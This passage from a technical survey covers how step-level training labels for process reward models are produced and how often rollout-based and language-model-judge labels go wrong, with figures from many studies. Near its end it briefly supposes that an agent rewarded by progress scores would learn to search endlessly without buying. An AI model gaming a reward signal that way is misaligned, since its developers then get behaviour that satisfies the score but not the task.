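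For a wrong prefix, the success value is the chance that the completer repairs the error plus the chance that it reaches the answer by invalid reasoning. For a correct prefix, it is one minus the chance that the completer later fails. A wrong step may therefore have a higher success value than a correct one.

If a completer recovers from a wrong step in 10% of rollouts, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the any-success rule marks the step correct 57% of the time. If the completer recovers in 30% of rollouts, the rule marks the step correct 94% of the time. The rule can also mark a correct step wrong when the problem is hard. If the completer finishes successfully from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail, and the rule marks the step wrong, with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

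| Step | Success value | Marked correct with 8 rollouts | Marked correct with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, sometimes repaired | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Wrong, often repaired | 30% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Correct, on a hard problem | 5% | 34% | 96% |

With eight rollouts, each wrong step is more likely to be marked correct than the correct step is. With 64 rollouts, all three steps are almost always marked correct. Soft labels avoid this saturation, but with unlimited rollouts they would still be higher for the wrong steps (0.10 and 0.30) than for the correct one (0.05).

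Raising the threshold for a good label doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring two or three successes would reject more of the wrong steps that the completer sometimes repairs, but it would also reject more correct steps on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths and found that performance got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend the any-success rule if rollout labels are the only option. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* found the same pattern with 16 rollouts. Requiring two successes instead of one lowered a PRM's F1 on a human-labeled test from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring three lowered it to 63.0.

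### The same step under another completer

The same step can get different labels from different completers. In the next table, a weaker and a stronger completer each label a correct step and a wrong step, again with eight rollouts and the any-success rule. The success values are invented.

| Step | Weaker completer's success value | Marked correct | Stronger completer's success value | Marked correct |
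|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on a hard problem | 5% | 34% | 50% | 99.6% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 30% | 94% |

The weaker completer usually marks both steps wrong, and the stronger one nearly always marks both correct. A stronger completer removes most false alarms on correct steps, but it also repairs more errors and so marks more wrong steps correct. In this example, the label depends more on which completer produced it than on whether the step is correct. Xie and colleagues consider this a basic conflict, because a step's correctness should depend on the reasoning and not on the model that continues it.

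A completer's training data can change its labels as much as its size can. Wang and colleagues trained versions of one completer on different sets of problems and compared each version's labels with the human labels on the 160 GSM8K steps. The labels matched much less closely when the training set left out the problems those steps came from. Wang and colleagues concluded that a completer should be trained on the problems beforehand. The same step can therefore get a different label depending on whether the completer was trained on that problem.

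The success value also changes when the same model is trained further. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 2,147 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts, but not in all of them. They took one failed attempt at each problem and cut it where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was closest to one half. Then they trained the model to continue from these prefixes, rewarding correct final answers. Compared with models that had ordinary training, it lost less accuracy when continuing from wrong reasoning. It also gained slightly less when given correct reasoning, because it was more likely to depart from that reasoning. A developer who uses the policy as its own completer would therefore get different labels for the same wrong steps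 before and after such training.

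## How often are rollout labels wrong, and can they be cleaned?

Rollout labels often put the first error in the wrong place. Ding and colleagues compared them with ProcessBench's human labels and found that the two differed on 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer, and on 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger mathematics model.

### Checking rollout labels against human ones

The study used four open completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each completer ran eight rollouts from every step, and the predicted first error was the first step from which all eight failed. A solution with no such step counted as correct. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the beginning to measure its success rate on that problem.

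Rollout labels placed the first error too early mostly on problems that were too hard for the completer. Qwen's late placements were concentrated on easy problems, while Llama's were spread more evenly. Ding and colleagues attribute this difference to Qwen's greater ability to correct errors. A strong completer keeps reaching the correct answer after the first mistake, so the label turns to 0 only after further mistakes accumulate. On problems the completer solved at least 75% of the time, the predicted error location was usually close to the human label, and larger misses were rarer.

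Sometimes at least one rollout from every step reaches the right answer, so a flawed solution is labelled correct. This happened much less often on problems the completer usually solved, probably in part because solutions to easy problems contain fewer errors to miss.

Labels look less accurate when counted by solution than by step, because one wrong label can make a whole solution count as wrong. If each label were independently right 90% of the time, all seven labels in a seven-step solution would be right only 48% of the time. Xie and colleagues counted by step, using part of PRM800K. Their any-success labels, also from eight rollouts, matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer, far below the 86% Wang and colleagues measured on grade-school problems.

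Bigger completers didn't help. General-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters reached 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics reached 66.5%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, since PRM800K's labelers also rejected correct steps that were too hard to verify. ProcessBench's labels are more reliable in this respect because it includes only solutions on which three experts agreed.

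### Why requiring more successes backfires

Both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues got worse PRMs when they required more than one successful rollout for a good label. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a second base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VisualProcessBench, a human-labeled test of image problems, its F1 was 65.6 with the any-success rule, 65.3 when a step needed two successes out of 16, and 62.7 when it needed three. (This F1 is the usual one for classifying individual steps, not ProcessBench's.)

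Suppose 100 steps each have exactly one success in eight rollouts. Seventy are correct steps on hard problems, and thirty are wrong steps from which one rollout still happened to reach the right answer. The any-success rule labels all 100 steps correct, so it mislabels the thirty wrong ones. Requiring two successes would label all 100 wrong, which fixes those thirty labels but mislabels the seventy correct steps. A stricter threshold helps only when most of the steps it relabels are wrong, and Li and colleagues suspect that too many of them are correct steps on hard problems.

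A false alarm can also remove a real error from the training data, because Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labeled 0. If a stricter threshold wrongly rejects step 3 of a solution whose real error is in step 6, step 3 stays in the data with the wrong label and the data no longer include step 6.

Soft labels avoid choosing a threshold, but they haven't worked better. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiments, hard and soft labels both gave an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. Hard labels did clearly better only after the team took 3 million samples and kept the half on which rollouts and a judge agreed. They think noise had hidden the difference before. They attribute soft labels' worse performance to the low targets these labels set for correct steps and to the crude estimate that eight rollouts give.

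They trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error, so their comparison varied the loss as well as the labels. Li and colleagues used cross-entropy for both, with 16 rollouts per step and no judge, and hard labels still scored higher, 65.1 to 61.5 on one base model and 65.6 to 62.2 on another. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain a gap that size. A PRM that accurately predicts a success value of 0.4 for a correct step on a hard problem will still classify the step as wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

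### Reducing the sampling error

Some repairs aim only at the randomness of a small sample. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that the fraction of successful rollouts is already the best unbiased estimate of the success value from the rollouts at that step, meaning the one with the lowest variance. To do better, they borrow information from the next step, which has rollouts of its own:

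$$\hat{V}_i = c\,\frac{m_i}{k} + (1-c)\,\frac{m_{i+1}}{k}$$

Here mᵢ is again the number of successes among k rollouts from step i, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is still right on average, but only if the completer itself wrote the next step, because the success value of a prefix equals the average success value over all the next steps the completer might write.

Borrowing reduces the noise from rollouts but adds some of its own, since the next step may have a higher or lower success value than average. With a success value of 0.5, eight rollouts, a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 among the success values of possible next steps, the standard deviation of the label falls from 0.177 to 0.160. About 9.7 ordinary rollouts would give the same result. In Sun and colleagues' own simulation, the benefit is equivalent to roughly two extra rollouts. In practice,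 they choose the weight separately for each step and leave the label unchanged if they find no weight that reduces the variance.

The effect on selection was small and uneven. When the PRMs chose among 32 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% with a PRM built on a DeepSeek model and stayed at 29.0% with one built on a Qwen model. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their PRMs could find wrong steps. The method may not help much with that, because when a correct step comes just before an error, the next step's low success fraction pulls the correct step's label down.

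Li and colleagues, in their work on learned reliability, leave the labels as they are and change what the PRM predicts. For each step, the PRM gives an expected success value μ and a concentration κ, which together define a bell-like Beta distribution over possible success values. The standard deviation of that distribution is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A prediction of μ = 0.5 with κ = 3 has a standard deviation of 0.25, so it allows almost any success value. With κ = 99, the standard deviation is only 0.05. Training rewards the PRM for giving high probability to the observed count, such as 11 successes in 16. A further penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from the observed fraction.

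A new selection rule that penalizes solutions with many uncertain steps may account for some of the method's gains in best-of-16 selection. But on VisualProcessBench, which tests how well models find wrong steps, the method changed F1 by only −0.6 to +1.2 points across four base models, compared with ordinary soft-label training.

Two of those base models also appear in the group's earlier threshold experiments, with the same training data and the same test. The any-success rule scored 65.1 and 65.6 in those experiments, compared with 61.0 and 62.9 for the new method. Treating sampling error more carefully thus produced worse judgments of individual steps than a rule that ignores most of the count. If a completer repairs a wrong step in 14 of 16 rollouts, the new PRM can correctly predict, with high confidence, a high success value for that wrong step.

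### Keeping the more reliable labels

Li and colleagues' earlier study offers another way to handle steps that barely succeed. Instead of relabeling them, a developer can leave out solutions that contain many of them. Their dataset has 565,096 solutions to image problems, and only 7.67% of these mix good and bad labels. They compared several subsets, each a quarter of the full size, by training a PRM on each:

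| Training subset | F1 on VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.4 |
| Lowest average success fractions | 64.2 |
| As many mixed solutions as possible | 64.7 |
| Highest combined score for mixture and reliability | 65.5 |
| Full dataset, for comparison | 65.1 |

The second and third subsets had similar shares of steps labelled bad, 12.6% and 11.0%, but different average success fractions, 0.60 and 0.72. Li and colleagues take the difference in F1 as evidence that barely successful steps add noise. But both subsets still beat the random one, so having more steps labelled bad seems to have mattered at least as much.

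Their combined score for a solution x is

$$\text{score}(x) = \big(p(1-p) + \alpha\big)\,R$$

where p is the share of its steps labeled good, R is the average success fraction of those steps, and α is a small constant, set to 0.05. For example, a six-step solution with four good labels averaging 0.75 scores 0.20. If all six labels are good and every rollout succeeds, the score is only 0.05, because the solution gives the PRM no contrast to learn from.

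Training on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random 10%. This took much less computation than training on the full dataset, but the F1 was only slightly higher. The score can't correct the mismatch between completion success and step correctness, because it defines reliability by success. A false step that the completer nearly always repairs has a high success fraction, so it raises the solution's score.

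### How SCAN cleans labels with rollouts alone

Ding and colleagues based their own cleaning method, SCAN, on what they had learned about early and late placement. It starts with a completer writing 64 or 128 solutions to each MATH training problem, which gives a good estimate of its success rate s on that problem. The rest of the procedure has three parts:

1. Discard problems on which s is low.
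2. Accept right-answer solutions to the remaining problems as fully correct, without running any rollouts from their steps.
3. For wrong-answer solutions, run eight rollouts per step until the first step with no successes. That step gets the label 0. The two steps before it get soft labels, equal to the success fraction divided by s and capped at 1. Earlier steps get the label 1.

The table applies the third part to an invented solution, to a problem that the completer solves 80% of the time.

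| Step | Successful rollouts | Any-success label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the real error is in step 4, SCAN's 0.31 is much closer to the truth than a label of 1. However, step 3, which is correct, gets only 0.63. Ding and colleagues found that softening two steps worked best. Softening none brought back the late labels, and softening all of them added noise throughout the solution. But if the error is in step 2 and the completer repairs it in seven of eight rollouts, step 2 still gets a label of 1.

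Dividing by s is meant to make labels from different completers comparable. Suppose a weak completer solves a problem 5% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time, and a correct first step changes neither rate. With enough rollouts, both would give that step a label of 1 after the division. Now suppose the weak completer recovers from a wrong step 2% of the time and the strong one 30% of the time. Their labels for that step become 0.4 and 0.6, so they still disagree. Because s is at most 1, the division can never lower a label, so it compensates for a completer that is too weak but not for one that recovers from wrong steps too often.

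Ding and colleagues report that cleaning with SCAN reduced the share of wrongly labeled solutions on ProcessBench from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Much of this improvement probably comes from dropping problems the completer does badly on. That would also explain why Qwen, the stronger completer, ended up with more noise. The solutions where it places the error too late are mostly on problems it usually solves, which SCAN keeps.

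On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on cleaned rollout labels scored an F1 of 60.8, and one trained without cleaning scored 52.5. Each was trained on 100,000 samples, with additional filtering by a judge. This comparison is a fairer measure of the effect of cleaning than the gain the paper advertises, from 19.9 to 59.1, because the 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to look for errors, before any PRM training.

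Even without a judge, SCAN does well for the compute it uses. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer and 101,000 samples, the PRM scored 56.8, about the same as a PRM trained on PRM800K. The 59.1 came from nearly doubling the data with labels from two more completers. But that PRM passed only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels, so false alarms on hard problems remain common even though SCAN discards the training problems most likely to cause them.

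The PRM was also better at catching calculation errors than logical or conceptual ones. In a check of 60 samples, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. Ding and colleagues concede that rollouts can't expose flaws in a right-answer solution if every step still leads to the right answer. SCAN accepts right-answer solutions to easy problems as they are, without checking them for such flaws.

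### Discounting rollouts that take the step back

Xie and colleagues go further and change what counts as a success. They have a language model read each rollout that reaches the right answer and decide whether a later step explicitly revises or negates the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. With enough rollouts, the success fraction would then estimate

$$P_C\big(\text{final answer} = a^* \text{ and } \tau_i \text{ not openly retracted} \,\big|\, p, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_i\big)$$

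This removes part of the mismatch, which more rollouts cannot do, but the labels no longer come from rollouts alone. Still, the model that reads the rollouts has a narrower task than a judge of correctness, since it only has to detect when a later step retracts something earlier.

The next table shows the share of PRM800K steps where the labels matched the human labels, before and after this correction. Two general-purpose Qwen models did the reading.

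| Completer | Uncorrected | 7B model reads rollouts | 14B model reads rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Even after correction, roughly three labels in ten were wrong. One reason is that Xie and colleagues keep the any-success rule. If three rollouts succeed and two of them openly retract the step, the step is still labelled good because of the third. That rollout may have ignored the false step or reached the answer by invalid reasoning. Checking for open retractions would also often fail on the DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues studied, because they rarely corrected errors openly. Nor can the correction fix a bad label on a correct step, since it only turns successes into failures.

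Xie and colleagues try to correct the remaining mistakes using the PRM's own scores. They train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score every training step. When a score differs from the label by more than a set margin, they replace the label with the score. They do this for three rounds, retraining the PRM each time and lowering the margin from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. This could work for scattered mistakes. If a completer happens to fail after one correct base conversion, the PRM may have been trained on enough similar conversions with good labels to score that step correctly despite its bad label.

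Systematic mistakes are harder to remove this way. If completers regularly repair a certain kind of error, the PRM learns to score that error highly, so its scores agree with the wrong labels and the labels stay in place. Xie and colleagues justify the procedure by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means the label is wrong. But they measured a label accuracy of 69.3% for the completer and reading model they used to build their training set.

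The resulting PRMs nevertheless improved a great deal on ProcessBench:

| Training labels | Errors located, MATH | Correct solutions passed, MATH | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Correct solutions passed, OlympiadBench | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rollout labels | 21.5% | 77.8% | 12.6% | 60.1% | 30.4 |
| After discounting retractions | 41.9% | 78.5% | 22.5% | 61.2% | 44.3 |
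| After relabeling as well | 55.2% | 79.8% | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |

The accuracies Xie and colleagues report for the middle row imply an average F1 of about 47, not 44.3. The original PRM gave the false claim that 481 is prime a score of 0.889. That score fell to 0.426 after the first correction and 0.358 after relabeling.

Nearly all the improvement is in locating errors. Xie and colleagues introduced relabeling mainly to recover correct steps that had been mislabeled as errors, yet the final PRM still rejected about 40% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, roughly the same share as the original PRM. They tested the PRMs only on finding errors and choosing among finished solutions, and say they lacked the computing power to train a policy using the PRMs as a reward.

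## What errors do language-model judges put into step labels?

A language-model judge assesses the step itself, as a human annotator does, so its labels don't depend on how well a model can finish the solution from that step. But judges often miss errors or attribute them to the wrong step.

### From a prompt to step labels

Zheng and colleagues gave each judge a problem and its solution, divided into paragraphs, and asked for the index of the first paragraph with an error. An answer of 2 gives steps 0 and 1 the label 1, gives step 2 the label 0, and leaves later steps unlabeled. On the cosine solution, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview checked each paragraph in turn until it reached the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). It tried 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and answered 2, as the annotators had.

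Other prompts require a verdict on every step. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, verify their 860,000 solutions this way. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a list of defects, each with an explanation, the affected steps, a severity grade and supporting evidence from the solution. They count a step as wrong if the judge cites it for any defect graded minor or worse.

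A judge may change its verdict on the same solution from one attempt to the next, so developers often collect several verdicts and take the majority. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 58.5 with one verdict to 61.2 with eight, and QwQ-32B-Preview's rose from 49.1 to 71.5. The single verdicts came from greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, so the vote may not account for all of QwQ's gain.

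### ProcessBench as a measure of label error

To calculate the share of wrong labels, you need the two accuracies behind the F1 score, weighted by the number of flawed and correct solutions. On the Omni-MATH part, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located the error in 36.6% of 759 flawed solutions and passed 90.9% of 241 correct ones, so it labeled about 497 of 1,000 solutions exactly right. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which had the best F1 in the original tests at 87.9, labeled about 789 exactly right.

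The next table gives the same share for the other three parts. The figures for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, come from *OPV* (2025).

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 79% | 65% | 57% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 90% | 83% |

Over all 3,400 solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was right on 60% and o1-mini on 85%. By the same measure, the rollout labels that Ding and colleagues checked were right on fewer than half of the solutions. Even Qwen, the weaker judge, did better than that, but it was also much larger than either completer and had eight votes.

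Within a year, developers could get labels of roughly o1-mini's quality from a model they could run themselves. Progress since then is harder to measure with ProcessBench, because no general-purpose model released in 2026 seems to have a score on it. In *GPRM*'s comparison (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), o1-mini is still the best judge. Wang and colleagues left ProcessBench out of their experiments because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning they wanted to test.

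### How 2026 judges do on harder material

Instead, they used Hard2Verify, an olympiad test by Pandit and colleagues that has 200 solutions with about nine steps each. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and the share of right steps that it passes. The score counts every step, not just the first error, so it isn't comparable with scores from ProcessBench.

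| Judge | Score on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 69.4 |

Opus was right 82% of the time when it flagged a step, but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. If Opus had labeled these solutions for a training set, it would have marked more than a third of the wrong steps as good.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has judges accept or reject whole proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of valid proofs but rejected only 49.0% of flawed ones. If half the proofs in a dataset were valid, about a third of the proofs Gemini accepted would be flawed, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5.5. Step labels require more than a verdict on the whole proof. When the test also assessed the judge's analysis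 and where it located the error, GPT-5.5's success rate on flawed proofs fell to 55.1%.

Outside mathematics, judges' accuracy depends heavily on what they are asked. On tasks where a model operates a computer, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol within 3.3 points of human performance at judging whether the model had completed a subgoal. *CatchBench* (2026) asked judges to name the decisive mistake in failed agent runs, and GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of runs. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed it in about half. A completed subgoal often leaves visible evidence, but finding the decisive mistake requires working out which of many actions caused the failure.

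Current judges can label short competition solutions fairly accurately, but even some of the strongest available models still make many errors when labeling long proofs and agent runs.

### Why judges usually miss errors

Most judges accept correct solutions far more reliably than they locate errors. The figures below are for the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. The gpt-oss-120b figures are derived from the precision and recall that *OPV* reports.

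| Judge | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 19.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31.0% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 86% |

A likely reason is that a judge must find a specific fault to reject a solution but can accept one without finding anything. Skill at solving problems doesn't remove this bias. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which specializes in mathematics, located only half as many errors as the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size.

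QwQ-32B-Preview has the opposite problem and rejects nearly half of the correct solutions. gpt-oss-120b also leans toward rejection on this test. It passed fewer than 1% of the flawed solutions as flawless, so when it failed to locate an error, it had nearly always flagged the wrong step. On *AdvancedMathBench*, however, it accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and rejected only 38.7% of flawed ones. The tests used different prompts, but difficulty probably matters too, because a judge that would catch a slip in algebra can still accept a plausible-looking gap in an advanced proof.

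When a judge misses an error, it gives the false step and every step after it a good label in the training data. A developer who knows the correct answer to the problem can catch some of these cases. A solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain an error, so the developer can discard it if the judge finds none. Zheng and colleagues discarded human annotations for the same reason, in fewer than 1% of cases. This check can't detect missed errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

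### What voting can correct

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts helps if the judge usually spots the error but sometimes misses it. If a judge flags a wrong step with probability 0.7 on each reading, the majority of 15 independent verdicts flags it 95% of the time. If the probability is only 0.4, the majority flags it 21% of the time, which is less often than a single verdict would. More verdicts reduce the random variation in the label but not the judge's bias, because the label converges to the verdict the judge gives more often. Sampling more rollouts has a similar effect on a soft rollout label, which converges to the completer's success value.

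Experiments on Hard2Verify show both effects. Wang and colleagues assembled panels of three to five jurors, who listed defects independently and then debated them under a moderator. When a majority vote replaced the debate, the panels flagged only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because jurors seldom cited exactly the same step. When the team instead counted a step as wrong if any juror cited it, they recovered most of the benefit of the debate, and two of the six panels did better than with the debate.

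A panel can beat a single judge even when all its members are the same model. Three samples of gpt-oss-120b that debated one another scored 82.3, while the best of the three alone scored 69.3. Nearly all of the gain came from catching more wrong steps. Many of a judge's misses are therefore lapses that the same model doesn't repeat on another attempt. But three samples of a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached only 72.5, so a panel is limited by what its members can recognize.

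More worryingly, a judge may miss the same errors that the policy makes, especially if both come from the same family of models. The best evidence for this is suggestive at most. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of wrong steps when judging its own solutions. It also accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% in GPT-5's. But GPT-5 also did worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply be harder for any judge to catch. A clean test would need solutions from different models with equally subtle errors.

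### What the prompt changes

The wording of the instructions seems to matter little for a strong judge. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on Hard2Verify with the benchmark's own short prompt and 83.9 with a much longer prompt written by Wang and colleagues. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. This result covers only one model on one test, and results might differ for a weaker judge.

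Letting the judge reason before its verdict matters more. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averages 37.2 on ProcessBench when it must give its verdict immediately. The same model scored 50.5 with a single verdict when Zheng and colleagues let it write a critique first. But in *OSWorld-Pro*, some judges did worse with a little reasoning than with none, possibly because the limit on their reasoning cut it short.

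Showing the judge the correct answer can bias its step labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that the answer made the judge focus on the outcome, so it marked flawed steps correct in solutions that ended correctly and sound steps incorrect in solutions that didn't. This brings back part of a weakness of rollout labels that the method was meant to avoid. The figures in *OPV* weakly support this finding. With the known answer in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b labeled about one percentage point fewer solutions exactly right on each of the GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench parts.

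Where a judge places an error also depends on whether it can see how later steps use the step it is labelling. In the work on GPRM, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that showing their model the later steps reduced the share of errors it misplaced from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute most of this to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until the solution returns to them. A judge that sees later steps may therefore give a label that a PRM cannot predict, because the PRM sees only the prefix.

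### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues combined judge and rollout labels by keeping a solution only if both labels placed the first error at the same step or both showed no error. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions.

The table shows what the filter does in four invented cases.

| True first error | Judge's verdict | Rollout verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, which the completer repairs | Step 3 | No error | Removed |
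| None, but the completer can't finish the problem | No error | Step 2 | Removed |
| Step 3, which the judge misses and the completer repairs | No error | No error | Kept as error-free |
| Step 3, noticed by neither until its consequences appear | Step 5 | Step 5 | Kept with the wrong location |

The filter works well when the judge and the rollouts make different errors. The judge's label doesn't depend on whether a completer can finish a hard problem, so it will often disagree when rollouts wrongly mark a step as an error. And if both methods mark the same step in a ten-step solution, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

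Agreement that a solution has no error is much weaker evidence, because both sources are biased toward that verdict. The judge passes a flawed solution when it misses the error, and the any-success rule passes one when the completer recovers from the error. The problem is worst for flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Suppose a dataset has 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions that all reach the right answer, which is close to the proportion in Omni-MATH. The judge passes 45 of the sound ones and 30 of the flawed ones, so 40% of the solutions it accepts are flawed. Rollouts succeed from nearly every step of both kinds, so suppose they pass 95% of each. About 43 sound and 28 flawed solutions remain, and the flawed share is still 40%.

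The filter could also skew the data toward easier problems, where judges and rollouts are both more accurate and so agree more often. The judge, the completers and the models that wrote the solutions all belong to the Qwen family, so they may make the same mistakes, which the filter would miss. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the remaining labels are wrong. A PRM trained on the filtered 40% did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. This suggests that the filter mainly removes rollout errors.

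### Scoring error positions by token probability

Consensus filtering still requires known answers because it uses rollouts, which depend on them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes uPRM, a method that uses neither known answers nor written verdicts. It takes a language model's judgment directly from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token.

For each possible position j of the first error, uPRM builds a copy of the solution with a plus sign after every step before j and a minus sign after step j. A language model then reads the copy, and uPRM records how probable the model finds each sign. The score of position j is

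$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a given step, scaled to sum to 1. For a solution without errors, every step gets a plus and the first term drops out. If the model gave the four steps of the cosine solution plus probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.70, the candidates would compare as follows. The products are the exponentials of the scores.

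| First error | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 1 | 0.95 × 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70 | 0.24 |

Scoring a single solution this way is like asking an ordinary judge for its verdict without the reasoning. uPRM also places many marked solutions one after another in the same context and averages their scores. The earlier solutions and their proposed marks then act as worked examples for the later ones. Marks that are consistent with each other make the later marks more predictable, which raises the joint score.

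A PRM proposes an error position for each solution in a batch, and reinforcement learning rewards it for proposals with a high joint score, so the method never produces a fixed set of labels. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplies the score and is also the PRM's starting point. The solutions come from PRM800K, without its human labels. The proposed positions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. The joint score was misleadingly high when every solution in the batch had its error at the same position, and the method needed a correction for this.

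On ProcessBench, scoring solutions jointly with uPRM instead of one at a time raised F1 from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K, from 42.8 to 52.6 on MATH, from 29.4 to 42.7 on OlympiadBench and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. The gains were larger on the last two, which are harder. The average after training is about 48, but the same 14-billion-parameter model already reaches 50.5 when it reasons before giving a verdict, and 52.2 with eight votes. Joint scoring thus recovers most of the F1 that the model loses by answering immediately. uPRM would still mark an error as correct if the model consistently took that error for valid mathematics.

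### Spending more computation on verification

Rahman and colleagues also don't use known answers, but they let the judge reason and run it many times. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model verified every solution 16 times. Each step's label was the majority of its 16 verdicts. The team then randomly picked one of the verifications that matched the majority on every step, so that a PRM could learn from its written reasoning as well as its verdicts.

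Two other methods also used extra computation. One took a vote only on whether the whole solution was correct and kept a verification that agreed with the vote. In the other, the judge criticized its first verification and merged the criticism into a revised one. Voting step by step gave the best training data, and the resulting PRMs slightly outperformed PRMs whose judge had seen the answers.

To check the judge's labels, the team annotated 788 steps in 75 solutions without looking at its verdicts. Single verifications agreed with the annotators on 76% of steps and the majority of 16 agreed on 89%, so voting removed more than half of the disagreements. But the solutions averaged between ten and eleven steps, so even the voted labels disagreed with the annotators on about one step per solution. Further votes are least likely to fix these remaining errors, because most of the judge's attempts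 already make them.

### Progress and proof as alternatives to correctness

Some methods ask the judge a different question. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) score the actions of agents that do simulated household tasks or shop online. They ask a general-purpose model, which answers yes/no questions with a probability, whether each action made progress toward completing the task. They gave the model no step labels and didn't fine-tune it, though they don't know what data its developer trained it on. The model can separate useful from useless actions even when every attempt fails. For example, it gives a high score for opening a fridge and a score near zero for a command that had no effect.

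These scores don't measure correctness, and they aren't independent of the outcome, because the model can read in the last line of the record whether the attempt succeeded. They can also favor the wrong kinds of action. Untrained shopping agents usually choose the wrong options and buy the wrong products, so choosing and buying scored below average and searching scored above. An agent rewarded for these scores would have learned to search instead of buying. Fan and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind.

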